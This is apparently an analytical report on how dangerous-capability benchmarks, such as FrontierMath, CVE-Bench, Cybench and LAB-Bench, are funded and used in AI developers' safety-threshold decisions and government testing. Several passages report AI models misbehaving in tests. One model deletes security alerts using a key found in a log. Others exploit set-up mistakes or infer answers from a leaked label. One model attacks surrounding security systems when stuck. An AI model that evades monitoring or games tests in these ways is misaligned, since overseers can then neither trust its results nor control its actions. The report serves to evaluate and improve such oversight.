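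Outsiders also can't compare companies, because a score on OpenAI's pull requests and a figure for how much research Claude leads have no common scale. Even one company's figures may be hard to compare over time. Anthropic's index could rise because Claude improved, because staff became more willing to delegate, or because a newer model rated the work differently. METR's time horizons are less realistic, but they put models from different developers on the same scale.

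Developers also decide which evidence goes into a system card. When OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 Sol in July 2026, it said the model had helped train a smaller model and saved researchers several weeks. Kirgis and colleagues found no mention of this in the 81-page system card, although it is the kind of evidence needed to judge whether a model has reached a threshold for AI self-improvement.

Independent tests can fill only part of this gap. Kirgis and colleagues wanted to test Anthropic's strongest model, Claude Fable 5, but could not because Anthropic had deliberately limited its abilities in frontier AI research. The limit may be a sensible precaution, but it means outsiders can test only a weakened version of the capability they are trying to measure. The researchers were still seeking fuller access at the time of their study.

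## Tests that developers paid for

When a developer reports a score on a benchmark that a philanthropy funded, it has chosen that test over the alternatives. If the developer also paid for the test, reporting the score is much weaker evidence of the test's merit, since companies usually report results from tests they commissioned. The evidence is stronger if a rival uses the test or the company relies on it in a safety decision.

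Developers can commission a benchmark and publish the scores, as OpenAI did with the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath. They can also hire a specialist firm to test a model on private tasks before release, or make a grant, alone or through a pooled fund, to a team that builds its own benchmark. These arrangements differ mainly in who controls the questions and answers, which became the subject of a public dispute over FrontierMath.

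### The FrontierMath dispute

Epoch AI, a nonprofit that studies trends in AI, announced FrontierMath in November 2024. More than 60 mathematicians had written original problems for it, and a typical problem takes a researcher in the right field several hours. Epoch AI kept the problems unpublished so that models couldn't learn the answers.

The announcement didn't mention that OpenAI was paying for the work. Epoch AI's contract required OpenAI's permission to disclose the funding, which Epoch AI got only shortly before OpenAI presented its o3 model on 20 December. The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* reported that the funding came to light just as OpenAI claimed a record score on the test. Epoch AI updated its paper to name OpenAI, but didn't yet explain that OpenAI could see the problems and their solutions.

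In January 2025, a contractor objected in a post on the forum LessWrong titled *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*. According to the post, most contractors had believed that the questions and answers would stay fully private and that only Epoch AI would run the benchmark. The contractor argued that people deserve to know, before they agree to do the work, whether it might help a company build more capable models.

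Epoch AI then published the terms in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*. OpenAI had commissioned and owned 300 problems. It had access to all the problems and solutions, except the solutions to a 50-problem "holdout" set that Epoch AI was still preparing. Epoch AI could test any company's models and publish the results, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else. Epoch AI had approached several other funders first, and the investor Nat Friedman had paid for a pilot. It also acknowledged that it should have been more open with the mathematicians, since the contract had not stopped it from telling them that an AI company was the sponsor.

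The worry was that OpenAI had used the solutions to raise o3's score. OpenAI staff denied training on the problems or using them to guide the model's development, and Epoch AI said OpenAI would not use them for training. But the holdout set wasn't ready, so Epoch AI couldn't yet confirm the score. There is no evidence that OpenAI cheated, but outsiders had to trust the company about a result it was using to promote a new model.

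Epoch AI later conceded in *What is Epoch* that OpenAI's exclusive access had "diminished confidence" in the scores of OpenAI's models. Epoch AI promised to keep ownership of future benchmarks and to offer all AI companies equal access.

The price of the commission is still not public. Epoch AI's *Funders* page gives amounts for donations but not for work that companies commissioned. It lists $70,000 from Coefficient Giving in March 2025 for improvements to FrontierMath, so a small part of the money was philanthropic.

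### Errors, correction and saturation

Epoch AI finished the original 300 problems in February 2025 and added 50 research-level problems, called Tier 4, that June. In January 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro solved 15 of 48 Tier 4 problems (31%) in tests that Epoch AI ran itself, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro solves math problems that stumped every AI model*. The previous record was 19%, set by Google's Gemini 3 Pro.

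In May 2026, Epoch AI announced on its page for *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. After a human review, it released a corrected version on 12 June that addressed errors in 42% of the problems. According to the website systems-analysis.ru, Epoch AI corrected 135 of the 350 problems and removed another 12, leaving 338. OpenAI, which owned the questions, paid for an audit of the data in 2026.

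As with developers' in-house tests, these errors probably lasted so long partly because the tests were secret, so few outsiders could run the problems and inspect the grading.

In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the 43 problems in the corrected Tier 4, missing about one. It later solved the only problem that no model had yet solved, as henry (2026) reported for the Chinese outlet QbitAI in *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4*.

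The corrections can explain only part of the rise from 31%. Epoch AI corrected 12 Tier 4 problems. Even if GPT-5.2 Pro had solved all 12 and lost credit for them because of errors in the benchmark, it would have solved 27 of the 43 problems, or about 63%, still far below Astra's score.

Epoch AI has since released a benchmark that avoids the dispute over access because there were no solutions for a sponsor to see early. For *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), it selected 68 mathematical problems that nobody had solved as of August 2026 and wrote them in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs.

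### FrontierMath and safety thresholds

OpenAI has used FrontierMath mainly to advertise its models. The *GPT-6 Astra* launch page puts the Tier 4 result, rounded to 98%, in its opening paragraph.

FrontierMath was widely adopted as a measure of progress, but there is no known case in which it counted towards a safety threshold. OpenAI's framework doesn't cover mathematics. Mathematical skill could help with AI research, but FrontierMath isn't among the five self-improvement benchmarks in OpenAI's *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* (2025).

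### Contractors' tests in system cards

Private tests by outside specialists get much less publicity than FrontierMath, but they are more relevant to the decisions that safety frameworks require. OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max card includes a cyber evaluation by Irregular, a testing company formerly called Pattern Labs. Irregular tested the model on attacking simulated networks, finding and exploiting flaws, and evading detection. The model solved 17 of 18 easy challenges, 9 of 17 medium ones and none of the 6 hard ones. The older GPT-5 did slightly better, solving 17 easy, 11 medium and 1 hard.

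Irregular judged that the model would give only limited assistance to a moderately skilled attacker, and that the results didn't suggest it could automate whole operations against reasonably hardened targets. That last phrase comes almost word for word from OpenAI's definition of High capability. A public benchmark has to serve many users, so it can rarely test for one company's definition this directly.

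However, Irregular's scores probably understated what the model could do. In OpenAI's own tests, the model did much better than GPT-5 and passed four simulated-network scenarios that GPT-5 had failed. OpenAI attributes much of the gain to "compaction", which lets the model continue a long task after it runs out of working memory. Irregular had the software for this but too little time to experiment with it extensively. OpenAI disclosed the limitation, and its Safety Advisory Group recommended continued work to ensure that outside testers get a model's best performance.

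OpenAI and Gryphon Scientific, a firm with experience of dangerous pathogens in national security work, wrote two private sets of biology questions. One covers sensitive information, and the other covers practical know-how that is hard to find in print. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max refused every question in the first set. It scored 77% on the second, just below the experts' consensus score of 80%, or above it if refusals count as successes.

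OpenAI writes that it used the harder multiple-response format for SecureBio's private virology questions, on SecureBio's recommendation. That format makes the comparison with experts much fairer than it was for o3. The GPT-5.2 card came out a month later, so its comparison was probably fair too.

SecureBio's work also appears in Anthropic's reports. *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) describes three tasks for biology agents that Anthropic and OpenAI used in 2025 system cards, including Claude 4's. The agent designs DNA fragments, tries to get a sequence past DNA suppliers' safety checks, or programs a laboratory robot to assemble DNA. The researchers published the benchmark about a year after its tasks first appeared in these cards.

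All eight models tested beat the median human expert on every task for which the models gave usable answers. The human scores may be too low, because the tasks required code where a biologist would normally use a design tool or work by hand. Results are also most limited for the safety-check task, where the danger is greatest, because three of the eight models refused every attempt and a fourth refused over 90%.

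The sources of Anthropic's outside cyber tasks are harder to trace. Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* describes Irregular as working closely with both OpenAI and Anthropic, but it is unconfirmed which tests in Anthropic's cards came from Irregular. In June 2026, Irregular released its own benchmark of offensive cyber tasks, such as reaching a restricted network.

### What developers disclose about payment

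System cards usually credit outside testers by name, but readers can rarely tell who paid them.

| Model (developer) | Outside organisation | Contribution | Is payment disclosed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (OpenAI) | Irregular | Ran private cyber challenges | Not in the account of the tests |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (OpenAI) | Gryphon Scientific | Helped write two sets of biology questions | Not in the account of the tests |
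| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (OpenAI) | SecureBio | Supplied virology questions | Not in the account of the tests |
| Claude 4 (Anthropic) | SecureBio | Built three biology tasks | Unconfirmed |
| Nova Premier (Amazon) | Nemesys Insights | Tested biology answers with experts | Not in the account of the tests |

Commercial firms such as Irregular presumably charge for their work, but calling any particular test in the table paid would be a guess. Liu and colleagues disclose more about funding than the developers do. They thank two philanthropic funders, Sentinel Bio and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, for supporting ABC-Bench. They also thank "additional collaborator organizations", which could include AI developers.

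The Amazon report shows that outside assessors can deliver bad news. In *Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier*, Krishna, Mehrabi and colleagues (2025) combine public tests, including ProtocolQA and Cybench, with a study by Nemesys Insights, which they call an independent auditor. Nemesys gave the model 120 biology prompts, and three experts scored each response. The model directly answered 44 of the prompts that experts said it should definitely refuse, a failure rate of 61%. Its direct answers averaged 8.7 out of 10 for accuracy.

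Nemesys concluded that the model routinely showed a capability "necessary but not sufficient" to cross Amazon's threshold for biological threats. At least in this case, the assessor could report bad news and Amazon published it, but Amazon decided how to respond and still judged the model safe to release.

### Anthropic's 2024 initiative

In July 2024, Anthropic offered to fund outside teams to develop tests, in *A new initiative for developing third-party model evaluations*. Its top priority was tests for the capability levels in its Responsible Scaling Policy. It wanted tests that were efficient, easy to run on existing systems and preferably large, with thousands of tasks. Open Philanthropy, in its 2023 call for proposals, had been willing to accept tests that were inefficient and hard to run. Anthropic also offered grantees advice from its staff, including the team that tests its models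 for dangerous capabilities.

In theory, the initiative was a much better route to uptake than the philanthropic calls, because the developer that would use the tests wrote the specification. But no published benchmark is known to credit the initiative, and no known system card identifies a test as one of its products. The announcement named no grantees. Epoch AI lists a "small pilot for new benchmark" for Anthropic in 2024, but nothing connects that pilot to the initiative.

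This null result is weak evidence that the initiative failed. Anthropic wanted hacking challenges without public solutions, and the best way to keep solutions private is not to publish the challenges. The Stack's *Anthropic dangles funding for AI model risk and capability evaluation tools* noted at launch that it was unclear how Anthropic would share what it funded. The initiative may have produced tests that Anthropic uses regularly, but the public can't confirm this or learn from them.

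### The AI Safety Fund

The Frontier Model Forum launched the AI Safety Fund in October 2023, mainly to support new evaluations of AI models. The fund started with more than $10 million from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and several philanthropic partners.

In *Latest from the FMF* (June 2025), the Forum reports that the fund supported the Virology Capabilities Test, one of the most widely used biology benchmarks. The size of the contribution is unknown. Meta and Reflection AI, which aren't among the fund's listed backers, also reported results from the test, so it was evidently useful to companies that hadn't paid for it.

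The fund also supported a framework from Nemesys Insights that uses about 1,000 prompts to test knowledge of bacterial weapons. The Forum withheld the data pending a review of whether publishing it would be dangerous. A paper on the framework has since appeared, but no known system card includes a score on the benchmark.

In December 2025, the Forum named 11 more recipients, which together had received over $5 million. According to its *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*, they include FutureHouse for benchmarks of experimental design, Nemesys for another benchmark, and SecureBio for tests of agents on tasks that could enable large-scale harm. The SecureBio project sounds like ABC-Bench, but Liu and colleagues don't mention the fund. No system card is known to use a benchmark that credits one of these grants.

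### Does the funder's interest distort the results?

A developer that pays for a test may influence which questions the testers ask, how they score the answers and whether anyone sees the result. Critics of FrontierMath worried about inflated scores, because OpenAI wanted its model to look capable. But a low score on a dangerous-capability test makes a model easier to release, so a developer might prefer a tester with too little time or poor tools.

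Inflated scores and rushed testing need different safeguards. Withholding the solutions makes a mathematics score harder to inflate, but it doesn't ensure that a tester has enough time to bring out a model's hacking ability. Irregular had too little time for this in its evaluation. There is no sign that OpenAI intended this, and OpenAI's own tests suggested that the model was more capable, but a company that relied only on Irregular's result would have underestimated the risk.

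The argument for paid tests is that the developer knows best what kind of evidence its threshold requires. Irregular could test a model before release and address the terms of OpenAI's threshold. A specialist's private tasks, like a developer's in-house tests, are also easy to replace as models improve. David Slater, co-founder of the security company Armadin, told Axios that his company considered public cyber benchmarks "totally saturated" by the end of 2025. Armadin sells an alternative, but Cybench's history supports his claim.

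Developers' funding of a benchmark seems less of a problem than their control over it. Anthropic gave API credits to the team behind ExploitBench, but OpenAI could still run the benchmark and now advertises a score of 100% for Astra. The Virology Capabilities Test received money from a fund that OpenAI backs, but SecureBio could test OpenAI's models itself, and it found a difference between o1 and o3 that had not shown up in OpenAI's easier version.

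## How benchmark scores enter threshold decisions

CVE-Bench, a set of 40 web-hacking tasks from a University of Illinois team, is the clearest case of a benchmark that a philanthropy probably funded and a developer relied on in a threshold decision. OpenAI uses it as one of three tests for High capability in cybersecurity and links the scores to a conclusion about each model in its system cards.

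### CVE-Bench and its funding

CVE numbers identify catalogued, publicly known software flaws. *CVE-Bench* (Zhu, Kellermann and colleagues, 2025) uses 40 serious flaws in free and open-source web applications, such as content-management systems and online shops. For each task, testers run a vulnerable copy of the application in a sandbox, an isolated environment from which an attack can't reach real systems. The agent has to attack the copy, for instance by reading data it shouldn't have access to, and a program checks whether it succeeded. In the original paper, the best agents succeeded on up to 13% of the flaws.

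Testers can give the agent a description of the flaw ("one-day" mode) or only a general description of the task (the harder "zero-day" mode). OpenAI used the zero-day mode and withheld the source code, so its models had to probe each application from outside. The flaws were already public, though, so the models' training data may have described some of them.

Daniel Kang, a computer scientist at Illinois and co-author of CVE-Bench, led two of the hacking projects that Open Philanthropy funded. CVE-Bench came out in March 2025, so the second grant, awarded that April, was too late to pay for the original work. The first grant, $800,000 in January 2024, could have funded it because the researcher, subject and date all match, but the grant description doesn't name the benchmark.

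### OpenAI's three-part rule

To set its rule, OpenAI looked at past cyber incidents that caused severe harm and involved either of the two routes in its definition of High capability: automating whole attacks, or automating the discovery and use of valuable flaws. It concluded that every incident had required the same three skills, and it matched each skill to a test.

| Skill | Test | Scoring | A limitation OpenAI acknowledges |
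|---|---|---|---|
| Finding and exploiting advanced flaws | Professional-level CTF tasks | pass@12 | Tests isolated skills along scripted paths |
| Working consistently, to attack at scale or avoid detection | CVE-Bench | pass@1 | Covers only web applications |
| Carrying out a whole attack | Cyber range (simulated networks) | A scenario counts as passed if at least one of 16 attempts succeeds | No active defenders, and less clutter than a real network |

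Each test has a pass mark, which OpenAI calls a "canary threshold". The cyber chapters of its cards from November 2025 to March 2026 don't give the numbers. If a model passes all three tests, OpenAI treats it as High. If it fails any of them, the Safety Advisory Group and OpenAI's leadership consider the results alongside other evidence. Until February 2026, they always concluded that such a model was below High.

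OpenAI considers passing all three tests necessary but not sufficient for High capability, so it may treat a model that passes them as High even if the model lacks the capability. The rule depends on each test being necessary. OpenAI says that flaws in web applications matter less to attackers than flaws in operating systems. A model that was excellent at attacking operating systems but poor at attacking websites could fail CVE-Bench, and under the rule that failure would count towards ruling out High capability.

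A high pass mark also makes a rule-out test more permissive, because more models fall below it. OpenAI defends requiring near-perfect consistency by arguing that even occasional mistakes, if they form a consistent pattern, are incompatible with the large-scale operations it is worried about. This is plausible for an attacker who must stay hidden inside one company's network, but a criminal attacking thousands of small websites could do a lot of damage with a 50% success rate.

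### From "not High" to "treated as High"

The table follows the rule through five models. The 87% for GPT-5.2-Codex comes from the card for its successor.

| Model | Professional CTF tasks | CVE-Bench | Cyber range scenarios passed | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (November 2025) | Below pass mark | Below pass mark | 6 of 8 | Not High |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking (December 2025) | Below pass mark | 11 points below GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 6 of 9 | Not High |
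| GPT-5.2-Codex (December 2025) | Highest so far | 87%, below pass mark | 8 of 11 | Not High |
| GPT-5.3-Codex (February 2026) | Same as GPT-5.2-Codex | 90% | 12 of 15 | Treated as High |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking (March 2026) | Met pass mark | Met pass mark, but below GPT-5.3-Codex | 11 of 15 | Treated as High |

On 11 December 2025, OpenAI wrote that the GPT-5.2 models did not have a "plausible chance" of reaching High in cybersecurity. Eight weeks later it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a specialised coding model, so the earlier statement may have been right about the models it covered. But a developer can't rely for long on a finding that its models are below a threshold.

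The February decision led to safeguards that included automated monitoring and restricted access to the model's advanced cyber capabilities, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the model "our first model that hits 'high' for cybersecurity", which is a stronger claim than OpenAI made in the system card.

### How much CVE-Bench mattered

GPT-5.3-Codex passed the CTF test with the same result as GPT-5.2-Codex, so unless OpenAI had lowered the pass mark, the CTF tasks can't have kept the earlier model below High. OpenAI said GPT-5.2-Codex fell short of High because it lacked consistency, which OpenAI uses CVE-Bench to measure. This is good evidence that OpenAI relied on CVE-Bench.

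However, the two scores, 87% and 90%, were very close. OpenAI ran only 34 of the 40 tasks because of technical problems, with three attempts at each, so the gap is about three attempts out of 102. If the attempts are independent, each score has a standard error of up to about 3 percentage points, and the two models could easily have finished in the opposite order on a second run. OpenAI calls their performance comparable. If it used a fixed pass mark, the mark must have been between the two scores.

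The cyber range showed a much clearer difference. GPT-5.2-Codex passed 8 of the 15 scenarios, and GPT-5.3-Codex passed 12 of the same 15. OpenAI describes this as a clear step up, and the result probably influenced the decision more than CVE-Bench did. GPT-5.2-Codex might well have stayed below High without CVE-Bench.

OpenAI keeps adding scenarios to the range, so percentages from different cards aren't comparable. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max passed 82% of the 11 scenarios in the December card for GPT-5.2-Codex, but only 60% of the 15 in the February card. OpenAI has also scored unintended solutions inconsistently. It recorded a partial pass when GPT-5.1-Codex-Max solved a scenario called Leaked Token by exploiting a mistake in the set-up, but a full pass when GPT-5.2-Codex also solved it by an unintended route. OpenAI then repaired the scenario, and GPT-5.3-Codex failed it.

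In another scenario, GPT-5.3-Codex triggered too many security alerts, found a key left in a log, and used it to delete the alerts. OpenAI fixed this oversight as well, and the model then failed the scenario. The final score therefore excludes a method that could work on a real, badly configured network.

Irregular, an outside security company that had tested earlier OpenAI models, saw much less improvement. It found GPT-5.3-Codex "materially similar" to GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.2-Codex. Irregular's *Model Evaluation* reports that GPT-5.3-Codex completed none of the scenarios in CyScenarioBench, a test of long, multi-stage attacks. The model often made partial progress but lost track of the plan or failed to adapt when an early assumption was wrong. Irregular ran the older models with different agent software, so small differences in the scores mean little.

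Irregular's result doesn't contradict the precautionary decision, because OpenAI claimed only that it couldn't rule out High capability. A month later, GPT-5.4 Thinking solved 5 of the 11 CyScenarioBench challenges at least once, although OpenAI gives its average success rate as 11%. GPT-5.4 Thinking looked slightly weaker than GPT-5.3-Codex on OpenAI's own tests but stronger on Irregular's, so clearing GPT-5.3-Codex because of one outside test would have been risky.

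### When the tests can no longer clear a model

The three tests lost most of their value for OpenAI's decisions once its strongest models could pass them all, even though models could still score higher on CVE-Bench. GPT-5.4 Thinking scored lower than GPT-5.3-Codex on both CVE-Bench and the cyber range but still passed all three tests, so OpenAI treated it as High too.

OpenAI's biology tests reached this stage earlier, and for them it does publish the pass marks. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives these results for the four tests related to High capability:

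| Test | Indicative threshold | Astra's score | Score with refusals counted as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| SecureBio virology questions | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| ProtocolQA, open-ended | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Tacit knowledge | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| TroubleshootingBench | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

Astra passed three of the four tests, or two if refusals count as failures. It failed ProtocolQA, which comes from the grant-funded LAB-Bench. OpenAI let the other evidence outweigh that result and treated Astra as High in biology. Under a rule like the one for cybersecurity, where a model has to pass every test, the ProtocolQA result would have counted strongly against High.

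That seems the safer choice, since it is hard to be sure that any one laboratory skill is essential. It also means two developers could report identical scores and reach opposite decisions, depending on whether they require a model to pass all the tests or most of them. OpenAI thinks the tacit-knowledge test may be saturated and TroubleshootingBench may be close to it, and is considering retiring both. ProtocolQA would then make up half of the remaining set.

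Rule-out tests can still work for a higher threshold. To check for Critical capability in biology, OpenAI used four harder tests of skills related to biological design, including three new ones. Astra fell short of the pass mark on all four. For example, it scored 0.40 on predicting how changes to a protein affect its function, where the pass mark was 0.60. OpenAI concluded that the model was not Critical.

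OpenAI calls the pass marks for these tests preliminary. It says those for the new tests were difficult to set, so it relied partly on a survey of 14 outside experts. It also retired two older tests, one of which had a flaw. Each question in that test had exactly one right answer among five. The model wasn't supposed to know this, but some intermediate versions worked it out from a label left in the test environment. Such a leak would normally raise scores, but Astra scored 0% on this test, compared with 7.6% for its predecessor. A score that low may reflect the test more than the model's ability.

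### The Critical finding for GPT-6 Astra

A model reaches OpenAI's Critical threshold in cybersecurity if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal. In August 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra was Critical. It had used the same reasoning for GPT-5.3-Codex.

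In September OpenAI went further and said that Astra met the threshold. It says its evaluation combined public and private benchmarks with expert-led tests. The only public capability benchmark it names is ExploitBench, on which Astra scored 100%. OpenAI doesn't mention CVE-Bench, CTF tasks or the cyber range in its account of the evidence.

OpenAI was concerned that Astra might have seen ExploitBench material in training, so it built a new version from 20 serious flaws in Chrome's V8 engine that had become public between June and August 2026. Astra took control of the engine far more often than the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. It also found two previously unknown flaws and used them in an attack, which is direct evidence of the ability the threshold describes.

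The expert-led tests provided the rest of the evidence. Astra found previously unknown flaws in a well-defended browser and combined them into an attack that ran commands on the computer when the browser opened a file. In a well-defended operating system, it combined several flaws to gain full control from an ordinary user account.

Astra's attacks on the browser and operating system come much closer to ruling in a risk than anything in the February decision, because they were examples of the dangerous activity itself. Even a perfect CVE-Bench score would show only that a model can reliably exploit fairly simple known flaws. OpenAI still had to judge whether success against a few targets amounted to success against "many" critical systems.

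Irregular's results were more mixed. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model could consistently find and exploit serious flaws in a range of targets, and that its use in attacks could pose meaningful risk to real systems. But Irregular saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. The two companies may have used different targets or defined "hardened" differently, so both could be right. Irregular's result is at least a reason for caution about how widely OpenAI's finding applies.

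OpenAI also used a capability benchmark, ExploitGym, to check Astra's behaviour. It gave models the benchmark's hardest tasks and watched whether they would attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving the task. GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56% of tests and Astra never did. A task that is too hard for a model can evidently still show what the model does when it gets stuck.

### Numbers in safety frameworks

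OpenAI publishes some of its pass marks in system cards and keeps others private, so it can change them without amending its safety framework. Magic and xAI include pass marks in their safety policies.

Magic, a start-up that builds coding models, uses a benchmark score as a threshold in its *AGI Readiness Policy* (2024). If one of its models scores above 50% on LiveCodeBench, a public set of competitive-programming problems, Magic must introduce a full set of dangerous-capability tests. If those tests aren't ready, it must halt further model development until they are. The best public model that Magic listed at the time had scored 48.8%. The threshold therefore serves as an early warning, and Magic doesn't have to claim that a model scoring 51% is dangerous. But a threshold so close to the best scores of 2024 can only trigger once, and after that the policy depends on the dangerous-capability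 tests.

xAI's *Risk Management Framework* of August 2025, which replaced a draft from February, sets two limits. A model must answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted queries, and its dishonesty rate must be below 1 in 2 on MASK, a test of whether models lie under pressure. Both limits concern how a model behaves, and neither concerns what it is able to do. The framework also lists capability tests, including Cybench, but doesn't attach a score to them. Cybench is therefore written into a safety framework in only the weakest sense, since no result on it would oblige xAI to do anything.

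Anthropic and Google DeepMind defined their thresholds in words. In its 2025 policy, Anthropic's first threshold for AI research was the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at the company. Anthropic ran Cybench on successive models, but the policy had no formal cybersecurity threshold that a score could cross.

Google DeepMind adds an intermediate step by setting "alert thresholds" on its tests, which a model should reach before it acquires the dangerous capability. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached the alert threshold for cyberattack in 2025, but Google DeepMind judged that the model had not reached the capability level itself. Using an imperfect test to prompt closer examination is sensible, although outsiders have to trust the judgement that follows.

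Outsiders can easily check a numerical threshold in a policy, but the number can become irrelevant within months. A threshold described in words lasts longer because the developer can replace the tests used to assess it, but it also gives the developer more room to explain away an inconvenient score. Publishing the current pass marks in each system card, as OpenAI does for biology, avoids much of this trade-off. Doing the same for cybersecurity would have let readers see how far GPT-5.2-Codex fell short of the pass mark on CVE-Bench.

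### Do these benchmarks support any decision?

A more basic objection to funding tests like Cybench and RE-Bench is that no score on them determines what a developer should do. A model that solves every Cybench task might not be able to break into a defended network, and one that matches human experts on RE-Bench's seven tasks might not speed up a company's research. Middling scores are even harder to interpret, since neither benchmark has an agreed score at which anyone should worry. On this view, the funders paid for measurements of progress that developers can report in a safety chapter without risking an unwelcome conclusion.

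Open Philanthropy accepted part of this criticism in its 2025 call, which asked for tests that could rule in a risk. It defended the first round on the grounds that government institutes had used Cybench and LAB-Bench. That is good evidence that the benchmarks are used, but it doesn't show that any result would have changed a decision.

CVE-Bench is a better reply to the objection. Its tasks are no closer to a catastrophe than Cybench's, and OpenAI's experts consider the vulnerabilities in them relatively straightforward. It became relevant to decisions because OpenAI specified which skill it represented, set a passing score and stated what would follow if a model scored below it. Another developer could have done the same with Cybench while models were still failing most of its tasks. The objection therefore applies partly to developers, who often report scores without saying what they would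 infer from different ones.

Funders can't write a developer's rule for using a benchmark score, but they could make it easier to write by asking grantees to state which skill a low score would rule out, why an attacker needs that skill, and what score would no longer be reassuring. Someone would still have to check the reasoning, and the CVE-Bench case shows how uncertain it can be even when a developer has worked through these questions.

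RE-Bench seems well suited to such a rule because METR measured how well human experts do on the same tasks. OpenAI's threshold for AI self-improvement refers to a mid-career research engineer, so a model that did far worse than experienced engineers would be easy to clear. But OpenAI cleared GPT-5.4 Thinking with other tests, including its private OpenAI-Proof Q&A. GPT-5.2-Codex has the best score OpenAI reports on that test, 8.33%, which is low enough to support a decision to clear a model.

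## Government testers' use of funded benchmarks

Government testers were using Cybench and LAB-Bench within about three months of their publication. In autumn 2024, the US AI Safety Institute (US AISI) ran both on an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release on 22 October. It then did the same with OpenAI's o1 before its release in December. UK AISI joined both exercises but used different tests.

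### The joint tests of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1

US AISI and UK AISI independently tested the upgraded Sonnet and shared their initial findings with Anthropic before the release. Their staff first ran preliminary versions of the tests to look for problems that might have limited the model's performance, then adjusted the prompts and software before running the full set. US AISI and UK AISI (2024) followed much the same procedure for o1.

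| Area | US AISI | UK AISI |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack | Cybench, all 40 tasks | 47 tasks, 32 of them private |
| Biology | LAB-Bench, five of eight categories | Did not publish its findings |
| Software and AI research | MLAgentBench, nine of 13 tasks | 14 tasks of its own |

Open Philanthropy later credited both US AISI and UK AISI with using LAB-Bench and Cybench, but US AISI produced the published results for both benchmarks. UK AISI may also have used LAB-Bench without publishing the results, since it kept its biology findings private.

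Neither institute reported results from an AI research benchmark known to come from the 2023 call. MLAgentBench tests whether an agent can improve the quality or speed of a machine-learning model. Sonnet averaged 57% and o1 averaged 48%, where 0% is the starting model and 100% is the best human result.

### How US AISI ran Cybench

US AISI gave each model ten attempts at every Cybench task. An attempt ended when the agent submitted the flag or had sent 100 messages, each containing one command. The Stanford team had allowed 15 rounds. The agent worked in Kali Linux, as in the Stanford tests, and also had a Python tool and Ghidra, a program for reverse-engineering software.

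The larger message budget clearly raised scores. The June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet had solved 17.5% of the tasks in the Stanford team's tests, but averaged 25.3% on single attempts with US AISI's agent. When US AISI counted only the first 15 messages, every model's score fell significantly. Going from 50 messages to 100 barely helped the upgraded Sonnet, but o1 kept solving more tasks as it sent more messages.

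The table shows the scores from the two reports. A dash means US AISI had not yet tested the model.

| Model | pass@1, Sonnet report | pass@1, o1 report | pass@10, o1 report |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | — | 34.5% | 45.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024) | 26.5% | 29.8% | 35.0% |
| o1-preview | 25.8% | 25.8% | 35.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) | 25.3% | 26.2% | 32.5% |
| GPT-4o | 19.0% | 21.0% | 27.5% |

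The upgraded Sonnet scored about 3 points higher in the later report, although the model and the 40 tasks were the same. Chance or small changes to the agent could explain the difference. Either way, it suggests that gaps of a few points mean little. US AISI concluded that the upgraded Sonnet's score was within measurement error of the best older models' scores.

o1's lead was larger. It solved every task that any other model solved, plus three cryptography tasks that none of the others did. It solved one of the three in all ten attempts. Experts from the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) also read records of the models' attempts and gave opinions on how realistic the tasks were.

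No model solved any of the 16 tasks that had taken the fastest human team more than 75 minutes. Cybench could therefore still have been used at the end of 2024 to rule out dangerous cyber capabilities, if someone had decided how low a score would need to be.

### How US AISI ran LAB-Bench

US AISI used 1,166 LAB-Bench questions from five categories: ProtocolQA, SeqQA, Cloning Scenarios, FigQA and TableQA. It made FutureHouse's original comparison with humans fairer by giving models a Python environment with biology software for SeqQA and Cloning Scenarios.

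US AISI also made the models answer every question. The human testers had been free to skip questions, so US AISI gave them the score expected from guessing on each one they skipped, such as a quarter of a mark for a question with four options.

The upgraded Sonnet did slightly better than the human experts on SeqQA and about as well on TableQA, but was significantly weaker in the other three categories. o1 matched the experts only on TableQA. Tools helped both models substantially with DNA and protein sequences but made little difference on Cloning Scenarios.

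o1 did reach expert level on Cloning Scenarios when US AISI asked each question 20 times and took the most common answer. This is a more realistic way to use repeated attempts in biology than pass@k. A hacker knows at once whether a flag works, but someone planning an experiment can't easily tell which of 20 answers is right.

US AISI also tested whether the multiple-choice format inflated scores. It rewrote 200 SeqQA questions so that models had to produce the answers themselves, and scores generally fell. Some of the drop came from strict marking, as when o1 gave a DNA length of 380 instead of 379. Even so, the result supports the concern that models get some multiple-choice questions right by eliminating unlikely options.

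### What the institutes said the results could not show

In both reports, the institutes warned readers not to take the results to mean a model was "safe or appropriate for release". They had tested a limited range of abilities during a short period of access, and real users would probably find ways to get better performance from the models. They had also spent much less on each task than it would cost to hire a human expert, so a determined user could afford many more attempts.

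The institutes tested an early version of o1 that often made mistakes when calling tools or formatting its output. They adapted their agents to help it recover, but said that a version better suited to tools might score higher.

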